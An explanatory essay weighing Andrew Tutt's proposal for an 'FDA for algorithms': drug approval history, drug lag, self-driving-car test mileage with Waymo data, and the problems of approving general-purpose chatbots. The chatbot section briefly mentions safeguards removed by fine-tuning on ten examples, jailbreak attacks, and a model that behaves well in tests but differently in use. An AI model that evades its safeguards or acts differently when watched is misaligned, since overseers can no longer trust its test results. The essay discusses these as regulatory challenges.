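# Criticisms of Andrew Tutt's "FDA for Algorithms" and the limits of the FDA analogy

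## What Tutt proposed and why he chose the FDA as a model

An "FDA for algorithms" is a proposed US federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. The best-known proposal is Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which he published in the *Administrative Law Review* while working as a lawyer at the US Department of Justice. He modeled the agency on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs and the riskiest medical devices before they go on sale. People now use the phrase for almost any scheme in which a government checks an AI system before release, so criticism of "an FDA for AI" may concern something Tutt never proposed.

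### How the FDA approves a drug

A company with a new drug tests it on animals and then, in phases, on people. Daniel Carpenter (2024) writes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that, in the usual sequence, Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials measure safety and benefit in people who have it. The company then submits a very large dossier, which the FDA uses to decide whether the drug may be sold.

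That decision concerns an intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers the product. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studied the FDA as a model for AI in 2024, the company and the agency agree on "end points", measurable outcomes that would count as success against a particular disease. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other purposes (off-label use), but the maker generally may not promote it for them.

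Once a drug is on sale, the FDA monitors it by collecting reports of harm from doctors and companies and searching health records for patterns. It can call for more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. The AI Now Institute considers these postmarket powers much weaker than the power to refuse approval, because a company has the most reason to cooperate while it is waiting for approval.

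Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, calls the core of this system approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to experiment with a product before marketing it, then uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may market all or part of it. Both elements are necessary, so the term excludes licences that depend only on a fee or a form and inspections that cannot stop a launch. Firms run more experiments under this system than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. They also have good reason to behave well toward the agency, because much of their profit will come from future drugs that need its approval.

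### A ladder of powers

Tutt considers a range of powers for his agency. The strongest is premarket approval, under which nobody may sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. In its lightest role, the agency would only set standards. It would sort algorithms into classes (he sketches a scale of five types) and write performance targets, such as a maximum rate of fatal crashes for a self-driving car. It would encourage designs that engineers can explain. It would also work out how to divide liability among coders, distributors and users, which is hard when a company can sell bare code that other people copy, modify and use in ways its author didn't foresee.

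Disclosure rules go a step further but leave firms free to release any algorithm they like. A mild rule might have an outside body certify an algorithm's code or training data, which would protect trade secrets. A stronger rule, modeled on securities law, would require the firm to publish a plain account of how well its algorithm works and which errors it is most likely to make. At the extreme, the agency could require firms to disclose technical details publicly, overriding state trade-secret law on public safety grounds.

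The agency gets a veto only at the top, and only over certain algorithms in certain applications. It would work with each applicant to design studies showing that the product met the standard. It could also attach conditions to its approval. Tutt imagines the agency approving a driving algorithm only as a cruise control for highways. He would allow legal penalties for off-label use of an algorithm and for marketing an unapproved one. Penalizing off-label use is stricter than the treatment of drugs, where off-label prescribing is lawful and common.

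Tutt's proposal would affect little ordinary software, a point critics often miss. He writes that, with a good enough classification, the "vast majority" of algorithms could escape federal scrutiny altogether. He sees no cause for concern even in most machine learning, since a wrong guess about which film or brand of soap a customer wants does little harm. He reserves scrutiny for the most opaque, complex and dangerous types.

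Tutt expects the agency to require approval for only a small class of algorithms, but he does not write that limit into its mandate. He wants the agency to have final authority over algorithmic safety in every kind of product, so the class would stay small only if the regulator chose to keep it that way.

### Why drugs?

Tutt's analogy starts from how little people understand about drugs. A company begins developing a drug with what Tutt calls little better than a smart guess about why it might work, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Side effects are hard to foresee because the body's chemistry is so complicated. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it found the use that made the drug famous, and Rogaine first reached the market as a treatment for high blood pressure, before anyone knew it could regrow hair.

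Tutt thinks trained algorithms are coming to resemble drugs in this respect. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that extracts rules from data instead of writing the rules themselves. They may understand the procedure completely and still be unable to predict how the finished system will handle a new case, or to explain how it handled an earlier one. He gives the example of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". IBM's engineers had several theories about the mistake but no certain explanation, and no ready way to teach the machine not to repeat it.

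Tutt thinks lawsuits would be an inadequate remedy, mostly because fault would be hard to prove. Suppose a hiring algorithm rejects too many applicants of one race. The cause might be a bug, skewed training data, wider social discrimination reflected in the data, or chance, and tracing it could be nearly impossible. Courts have a workable standard for negligence by a person but no equivalent for an algorithm. They would also have to divide the blame among the firm that wrote the code, the firm that supplied the data and any human who confirmed the result. Tutt also expects lawsuits and damaged reputations to work too slowly against harms that are grave but rare, or that take a long time to appear.

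The controlled trial connects these points to the FDA in particular. A trial can show that a drug helps, and how often it harms, even if no one knows how the drug works. If the same holds for algorithms, a regulator can evaluate one from enough results without understanding its inner workings. This is probably the soundest part of the analogy, but Tutt hardly discusses the fact that a trial needs a stable product and a stated use to test. The AI Now Institute points out that a drug is a fixed object, while many AI systems keep changing after release.

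### Two disasters

Tutt says history is the better answer to sceptics, and he presents the FDA's history as a series of crises. The Food and Drug Act of 1906 set rules on purity and labelling, but anyone could still sell almost any medicine without testing it. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial drug, with sweet-tasting diethylene glycol to make it easier for children to take. The FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was poisonous, but the company did not test the mixture for toxicity. The company tried to recall the medicine without telling anyone it was poisonous, and more than a hundred people died before the FDA tracked down the remaining stock. The following year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which authorised premarket review.

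The new law did not specify how much testing was enough. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale abroad, without any controlled trials. The firm had already distributed tens of thousands of doses, which was legal because doctors could give patients any new drug if they called it an experiment. The FDA held up the application for a year, apparently because the claims of low toxicity did not fit the results of even cursory animal tests. During that year, thalidomide was found to cause severe birth defects, which disabled thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States. Congress then tightened the law again, adding safeguards for human subjects and strict controls on clinical trials.

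From this Tutt infers a pattern in which a disaster happens, the public demands protection, and Congress enlarges the FDA's powers. Since algorithms could produce the same kind of disaster, he would rather create an agency for them before one happens.

Thalidomide supports Tutt's argument better than the 1937 deaths do, because its worst effect was one that nobody had thought to look for. A routine toxicity test would have prevented the 1937 deaths, so they are a reason to require testing in general but have little bearing on products that nobody understands.

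A history of disasters also captures only one kind of regulatory mistake. The victims of a harmful drug are visible, but the people who would have been saved by a useful drug that arrived years late can only be estimated statistically. Critics of the FDA call this delay drug lag and blame it on the time and cost of approval. Tutt does not discuss it. The omission is awkward because a year of delay protected American children from thalidomide. His article does not show whether such delays do more good than harm across all drugs, including the harmless ones.

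### One agency

Supporters of premarket approval could still assign it to the states or to sector regulators, which each oversee one field, such as road safety or aviation. Tutt thinks the case for the states is weak. He argues that state judges would adapt old legal principles to new machines slowly and unevenly, and that companies would face up to fifty different standards for products that routinely cross state lines. He expects firms to prefer a single national rule, partly because federal law could shield them from local liability.

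Tutt also argues against relying on sector regulators. The same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and two agencies could then regulate it differently. They would not easily learn from each other's experience. Each would have authority over a small part of the field and too little expertise or motivation to regulate it well. Tutt takes this reasoning from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who argued for a single consumer finance regulator before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau existed. He treats that bureau as a template.

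Tutt is less clear about what would happen to the existing regulators. In one passage, he says a central agency would add expertise while the others kept primary jurisdiction over their own technologies. In another, he says it must have "ultimate authority" so that no other agency can undercut it. The second version would have much more power, because it could overrule the road safety regulator instead of only advising it. The objections to a central agency apply mainly to this version.

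Concentrating power in one agency raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Tutt concedes this risk but replies, in the same sentence, that the alternative is more likely to be "incoherence and inaction". Elsewhere he mentions capture only to say that state legislatures suffer from it too, and that two agencies with shared responsibility are harder to capture than one. The second point seems to conflict with his wish for a single agency with the final say.

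### The objections he expected

Tutt briefly answers three objections. The first is that it is too soon to regulate an infant technology. He replies that algorithms develop so fast that "too soon" will almost immediately become "too late". The second is that algorithms don't need close oversight. He answers that opaque, complex and occasionally dangerous products are exactly the kind that do. The third is that regulation is harmful in principle. He says that some regulation is inevitable, so the choice is between piecemeal rules after the fact and comprehensive rules made in advance.

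In his reply about timing, Tutt correctly predicted fast change, although fast change also makes it harder to write a lasting standard. His reply about inevitability is weaker, because someone can accept that some regulation will come and still think that requiring approval before sale is the wrong kind.

### Who the critics are

Few critics in this debate respond to Tutt himself, but Joshua New and Daniel Castro (2018) do so by name in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They object that harm in consumer finance looks nothing like harm in health care, so judging an algorithm takes knowledge of its field. They add that a new agency would struggle to hire experts, just as existing agencies do. Both points directly challenge his case for a central agency. They also complain that such a regulator implies that all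 algorithms pose the same level of risk, but Tutt wrote the opposite.

Some years before Tutt's article appeared, Adam Thierer was already arguing against making innovators ask permission in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) defended "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), which Thierer and Neil Chilson wrote for the R Street Institute, criticizes the licensing of powerful AI systems, an idea senators and witnesses had discussed at a hearing that May. Despite its title, the paper does not name Tutt.

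The same two authors returned to the subject in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, after Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of releasing advanced models only once they were proven safe, like a drug. They make the argument from drug lag, again without mentioning Tutt. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) has also criticised the White House's vetting plan, arguing that certification would give a false sense of security.

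Academic work on the question is mostly about feasibility. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Carpenter, whose earlier history of the FDA is one of Tutt's main sources, mentions the 2017 proposal in a single line. He writes about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which have no single stated use for a regulator to test.

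## The self-driving car: what proof before sale would cost

A self-driving car is a favorable case for Tutt's idea because it has one obvious use and a regulator can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Tutt sketches a standard that would require the agency to be 95% confident that the car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a limit he takes from the US death rate in 2012. He does not calculate how much driving it would take to reach that confidence.

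### How many miles the test takes

The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If a car averages λ fatal accidents per mile, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the limit of 1.13 per 100 million miles, the car must drive so far without a fatal accident that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That happens when λm = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, which makes m about 265 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12 years.

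Even a car twice as safe as the limit would probably fail the test. It would average 1.5 fatal accidents over that distance, with only a 22% chance of having none. The agency could allow some accidents in exchange for a longer test, provided it set the number of accidents and the length of the test in advance.

| Fatal accidents allowed | Miles needed | Years for 100 cars | Chance that a car twice as safe as the limit passes |
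|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 265 million | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 420 million | 19 | 31% |
| 2 | 557 million | 25 | 39% |
| 12 | 1.7 billion | 79 | 82% |

Kalra and Paddock did much the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, or 12.5 years for the same fleet. They also calculated that estimating the fatality rate of a car as safe as a human driver to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. The fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car's safety before sale, at least for deaths.

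More money could shorten the 12 years, since 2,000 cars could finish the shortest test in about seven months. But testing on public roads endangers the public much as deployment does. A car exactly at Tutt's limit would have about three fatal accidents in 265 million miles, and the victims, unlike patients in a drug trial, would not have volunteered. A trained operator behind the wheel might prevent some of those deaths, but then the trial would measure the car and the operator together.

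### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, slightly more than the 265 million in the calculation.

Waymo would still have failed the zero-fatality test. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that two fatal crashes had involved Waymo cars by about 127 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either, but Tutt's wording covers fatal crashes regardless of fault. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need at least 557 million miles to pass. Another fatal crash followed in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

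The evidence on lesser crashes is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), similarly found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The figure for reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

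Zipper quotes engineers who remain unconvinced because Waymo has mostly driven on slow city streets, and because its cars run empty for about half their miles in California, with no passengers who could be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians. It adds that crashes that set off an airbag fell by a similar amount, and that this measure doesn't depend on whether the taxi has passengers. This is a good answer on injuries, but Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

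Very little of this evidence existed when the public service began. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, about 2% of the minimum for Tutt's fatality test. That was enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions. The comparisons with human crash rates came later, at 7.1 million driverless miles and then at 56.7 million (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026). Waymo describes its current figures as validation after deployment. If a regulator had required this evidence before allowing the service, Waymo could not have collected most of it.

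An agency using Tutt's sample numbers could also reject a car that was far safer than the drivers it replaced. Tutt adds a second limit of 80 injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo has about 67 injury crashes over that distance, so it would pass narrowly at best, and could fail if enough of those crashes hurt several people. Yet by Waymo's estimate, human drivers on comparable streets have 377. Tutt's limit comes from a national average that includes freeways and quiet roads, while Waymo works in dense cities. The national average also counts each crash once against the combined miles of all the vehicles involved, while a driverless fleet's rate would count the whole crash against the fleet's miles alone.

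### Drug lag

If Waymo's estimates are right, its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Most of that benefit would have been lost if Waymo had spent twelve more years testing with 100 cars, much as patients lose the benefits of a new drug during the delay before approval, known as drug lag.

The argument dates from 1973, when William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the new drugs available in Britain and the United States over the previous decade. He found that drugs available in both countries had usually reached British patients first, and that several times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The same year, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law that followed thalidomide. New drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, and he judged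 that this loss outweighed the harm the law prevented.

Critics of the FDA attribute this to its officials' incentives. Officials can expect hearings and headlines if they approve a harmful drug, but they seldom hear complaints if they delay a good one. They therefore have reason to ask for another study even when people will probably die because of the delay.

Peltzman's numbers don't show how much of the decline in new drugs the law caused. The decline had started before 1962, and it happened in other countries too.

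Later research gives some support to both sides. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But in the same year Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

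The FDA is also no longer slow by international standards. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that new drugs approved between 2011 and 2015 had a median review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 days at the European Medicines Agency. Wardell's comparison therefore no longer describes the agency well. The finding does not rule out drug lag, though, because most of the delay comes from the years of trials before an application, and regulators everywhere may require too many trials.

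Ronald Bailey applied the argument to AI in Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. He was criticizing the licensing proposals at the May 2023 Senate hearing, not Tutt. He says delayed drug approvals cause more deaths than quick approvals of drugs that are later withdrawn. He cites no study, but the estimate by Philipson and colleagues is consistent with his claim. He also complains that a drug takes 12 to 15 years to go from laboratory to patient. That figure includes research that a company would have to do under any system, so the FDA is responsible for only part of it.

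In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, objects to the vetting process for AI models that the White House was considering. He argues that requiring approval gives too much power to unusually risk-averse people, who might block a life-saving AI service on a hunch. As evidence, he notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, down from 50 in 2024, even though companies were testing more candidates. A drop of four in one year is weak evidence that the FDA is too cautious, since the total also depends on how many candidates work.

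Neither Bailey nor Marchand estimates how much harm a delay to AI models would cause. Waymo's data make such an estimate possible for self-driving cars, and it is the strongest evidence here that the drug-lag argument applies outside medicine. However, the estimate relies on data from a company that succeeded. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had a worse crash rate than human drivers in San Francisco, and a regulator in 2020 could not have known which company would turn out well.

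### A product that keeps changing

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so a ten-year-old trial still applies to what the pharmacist sells today, but companies like Waymo update their software frequently. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University whom Zipper interviewed, thinks the companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a bad update could make a safe car dangerous overnight.

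Under Tutt's fatality limit, that would come close to banning updates. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, a rate only a large commercial service could reach. It would still have to freeze its software for nearly 16 months to complete the shortest test. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. The pooled record is good evidence that the company makes safe software, but much weaker evidence that its latest version is safe.

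Freezing the software can be dangerous as well. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty update might have caused the problem. If so, a review might have caught the fault, but a rule requiring a full review of every change would also have delayed the repair.

The FDA already faces this problem with medical software. Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, argued that approval based on clinical trials is costly and slow, and suits products that don't change. He was writing about medical algorithms, not responding to Tutt. He would keep moderate preapproval for high-risk algorithms and ask only that developers register the others, with strong postmarket monitoring of both. Developers would also have to disclose information about their algorithms so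 that hospitals, insurers and doctors could keep checking them in use. Algorithms could improve much faster under this system, but patients would sometimes be the first to encounter an error. The system also depends on hospitals having the staff and motivation to check.

The FDA has since moved some way in Price's direction. In 2022 Congress authorized it to approve certain changes to a device in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A car company could use such a plan to retrain its software on new data, as long as each version passed a fixed set of tests. The plan would not cover an unforeseen repair or a new use.

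The FDA had authorized almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices by early 2025, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), so the agency's rules have not closed the market to them. The article also argues that repeated local monitoring after sale should be central to the development of medical AI.

Critics still find the process too rigid. In 2026 the FDA rejected a petition from Harrison.ai, a medical AI company, for a different route to market for some radiology software. Two Massachusetts General Hospital doctors, Dreyer and Hillis, attacked the decision in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, published in RealClearHealth. They cite a review that found 97% of AI devices for eye care available in the European Union and only 8% in the United States. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can report 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States. Dreyer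 and Hillis disclose ties to the company through board service and joint research. Their figures show a large gap in availability, but they don't show whether European patients are healthier as a result or whether European regulators accept weaker evidence.

### Cheaper forms of proof

A defender of Tutt can reply that no sensible agency would demand 265 million miles before the first sale. The agency could instead grant conditional approval, as in Tutt's example of highway-only cruise control. A narrow license limits the harm an untested car can do, and the maker doesn't have to prove everything at once. But it does little to shorten the fatality test. Freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a fair benchmark there would be stricter and would take more miles to meet. The agency would have to grant the license on less evidence and gather the rest after deployment.

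Waymo already releases its service in stages, as it described for four new cities in July 2026. Its cars run first with a specialist on board, then without one for employees, and then for the public. An agency could take over the decision to move to the next stage and require a good record at each one. But the early stages are too small to reveal rare harms. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that neither Waymo nor Cruise reported any injury crashes during their driverless pilots in San Francisco. In October 2023, after Cruise had moved on to wider deployment, one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet. Staged release limits how many people are at risk, but it cannot promise that the public will be safe while the evidence is still being gathered.

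Simulation can test a self-driving car without putting anyone at risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But fatal crashes between human drivers reflect human mistakes, and would be unlikely to include one like the crash that Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes. In October 2025, a Waymo without clearance for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a traffic lane. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

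The agency could also use a surrogate measure, a common event that stands in for a rare one. For some serious diseases, the FDA may accept a shrinking tumor as provisional evidence that a drug will prolong life. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar method, comparing collisions at several levels of severity with human benchmarks. If injuries can stand in for deaths, the mileage becomes manageable, since a car could meet Tutt's injury limit after about 3.7 million miles without an injury. The agency would then have to assume that a car with few minor crashes also has few fatal ones. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that one reason to doubt this is that robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts.

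In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that Kalra and Paddock assume an unrealistic degree of ignorance before testing begins. Anyone who builds a car already has reasons to think it safe, and test miles add to that confidence. A shorter test is therefore reasonable, but its result depends heavily on how confident the regulator was at the start. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

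The drug-lag argument also tends to overlook that approval forces companies to produce evidence. Federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. An agency with a veto could refuse to let a company operate until it supplied the data. A disclosure rule could get the same mileage figures without delaying anyone, but it would not make a company run a study it preferred to avoid, or keep a car like Cruise's off the road while the agency reviewed the results.

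## The general-purpose chatbot: what would be approved, and for what use

A regulator can judge a self-driving car by its crashes because the car has one job. People use a chatbot like ChatGPT for thousands of tasks, many of which its maker never planned for. Before an agency could approve a chatbot, it would have to decide what the product was and what it was for.

### Five types of algorithm

Tutt defines algorithms as instructions that a computer can execute. This covers all software, including the small program that starts a computer. He narrows the scope with his scale of five types.

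| Type | Name | What puts an algorithm there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | It follows fixed instructions and is entirely deterministic |
| 1 | Grey Box | It is not deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain it |
| 2 | Black Box | It has emergent properties that are hard or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | It can pass a Turing test |
| 4 | Singularity | It can improve itself recursively |

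A current chatbot belongs at least in Type 2, since nobody can reliably predict or fully explain its answers. Whether it belongs in Type 3 depends on whether it passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with five-minute conversations. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

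Any customer could move the same model between Tutt's Type 2 and Type 3 by writing a few lines of instructions that change whether it passes the Turing test. Tutt treats passing as a sign that an algorithm has reached human intelligence, but five minutes of small talk mostly tests imitation and provides no evidence of sentience.

A bigger problem is that the scale doesn't measure harm. Types 0 to 2 rank software by how hard it is to understand, and Types 3 and 4 by how capable it is. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Tutt uses as an example of machine learning, would be Type 2, though its mistakes can only lose it a game. The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, would be Type 0 because it followed a fixed rule. In both crashes, it relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

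Tutt offers the table only as a possible scale. Elsewhere he wants the agency to classify algorithms by their potential for harm as well, including harm from misuse. Classifying by potential harm works for software that drives a car or runs a power grid, where the effects of a failure are obvious, but it works badly for a chatbot, whose danger depends on what the user asks and which tools it can operate.

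### The conditions that make approval work

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask what made approval workable for drugs and whether frontier models share those features. They focus more on the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 than on Tutt's article, and they take no position on whether the FDA's own system is good. They argue that a regulator needs to know what the product is, who makes it, and what can go wrong and how often. The regulator also needs to see how the product is developed and tested, which is fairly easy with drugs because trials involve registered compounds, hospitals and outside scientists.

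The product to be approved is hard to define because customers keep altering AI models. Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so the FDA can pool the results of thousands of people. Many AI customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Customers can also add software that lets a model search the web, run programs or carry out long tasks. A model approved for conversation could start sending emails and deleting files without any change to the model itself.

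If every altered copy counted as a new product, the agency would receive more applications than it could handle. Carpenter points out that inspectors who spread their attention over so many models would miss more of the dangerous ones. If only the original counted, a copy without safeguards would need no approval. If the agency compromised by requiring a new review only for important changes, it might have to test a copy to find out whether it needed review, because Qi's ten examples show that a tiny change can be important.

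Approval might also have to start before a model is released. A drug that fails its trials does no harm once it is shelved, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve large training runs too. That would go well beyond Tutt, who wanted approval before distribution or sale.

The producer is easier to identify, at least for the original model. The FDA holds a drug's "sponsor" (the company that files the application) responsible, even if someone else discovered the drug. For a leading chatbot, the sponsor would be a company like OpenAI or Google. The producer is harder to identify when a hospital or bank builds its own service on the model. The hospital or bank may make the choices that matter most for safety, yet Carpenter and Ezell expect such firms to have less expertise than the developer and little access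 to the developer's private information.

Open weights make this worse. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and modify a copy. The agency could not recall those copies, and many of the people using them would have no compliance department for it to contact. Drug regulators get help from doctors, who control prescriptions, and from insurers, who can refuse to pay, but AI has few equivalents so far.

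The regulator would have some advantages with the most advanced models, though. Training one takes so much computing power that data-center operators could probably detect it, and the cost keeps the number of developers small. Carpenter and Ezell think approval would be more feasible in such a concentrated industry, but they warn that better algorithms could lower the cost and that developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

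The list of possible harms is the hardest condition to meet. Carpenter illustrates it with a model from insurance. If harmful events happen at an average rate of λ a year and each does μ of harm on average, the expected harm over t years is λμt. For liver damage from a drug, trials can estimate λ, and medical records show what the damage usually leads to. For a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon, no record exists from which to estimate either number, and the worst case may be worse than anything that has happened before.

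Carpenter states the requirement formally as countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of events that cannot happen together add up to the probability that one of them happens. The sum is only useful to a regulator who knows which events to include, but regulators don't have a complete list for drugs either. Nobody listed birth defects as a possible effect of thalidomide. A trial can count deaths from every cause without listing the causes in advance, so an incomplete list doesn't rule out approval. The more important difference is that a drug's unexpected harms mostly appear in patients or their children, where doctors can look for them, while a chatbot's worst effects could reach people who never used it. A trial with a few thousand users would probably miss those effects.

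AI companies look for such harms mainly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to a financial stress test, which also depends on testers imagining what could go wrong. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training could also teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use, a concern that drug regulators do not have about a molecule.

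Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet. They see the biggest obstacles as enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they reject the idea that approval could never work. The FDA itself did not get its veto for decades, because that power depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. They would begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them while test methods improve. They admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness if the first catastrophe is irreversible.

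One shortcut would be a surrogate measure, like tumor shrinkage in cancer trials. Carpenter suggests that "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, might serve as one. Researchers had already built a system in which one model attacked another, often succeeding in fewer than twenty attempts. A regulator could easily measure how often such attacks work, but it would be much harder to show that this success rate predicts catastrophes. Cancer researchers can compare tumor shrinkage with how long patients lived, but there is no series of AI catastrophes to compare with jailbreak success rates.

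### Letters, symptoms and code

If an agency tried to approve a single model that drafts letters, advises people about symptoms and runs code, "safe and effective" would mean something different for each use.

Effectiveness at writing letters would be easy to test. The agency could measure how long people take to write one with and without the model, and ask readers to rate the results. Safety is harder to test, because a model that writes persuasive letters for charities can also write them for fraudsters. Users may also be the wrong people to judge the model, because, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses, the people who use an AI system are often not the people it affects. For example, a landlord might be happy with an eviction letter that misstates the tenant's rights.

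Advice about symptoms looks most like medicine, and the result of a trial can depend heavily on whether it tests the model alone or people using it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain, some of whom could consult one of three chatbot models from 2024. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important details, and some missed or ignored good suggestions. An agency that tested only the models would have approved a product that, in this experiment, worked no better for users than their usual sources. Newer models may do better, but the agency would still have to test them with real users.

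Ruling out rare mistakes would take a large trial. Suppose a chatbot answered 10,000 symptom questions without one dangerous reply. By the same arithmetic as for a car with no fatal crashes, the agency could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At a million questions a day, that would still allow up to about 300 dangerous replies. The bound would hold only if the test questions resembled the ones people really ask.

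When a model is used for coding, most of the danger comes from the systems it can access. A mistaken command that does nothing on an isolated test machine might wipe a hospital's records on a live one. A trial would have to specify the model's tools, its permissions and how closely a person checks its work. A customer who changed any of these would have a setup the agency had never tested.

If the agency approved the model for only one of these uses, almost everything people did with it would be off-label. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in a study with OpenAI, found that programming made up about 4% of messages to consumer versions of ChatGPT, so approval for programming alone would have left about 96% off-label. By comparison, David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States were off-label. Those patients also had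 a doctor involved, whereas people can use a chatbot without any professional oversight.

A broader label, such as "general assistance", would leave no use off-label, but a trial would have nothing definite to test. The AI Now Institute notes that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific claims that a regulator could check. Under a narrower label, Tutt's idea of penalizing off-label use could make it illegal to ask a coding assistant about a headache. The agency could instead require the maker to block such questions, but the filters would make mistakes and the product would become less useful.

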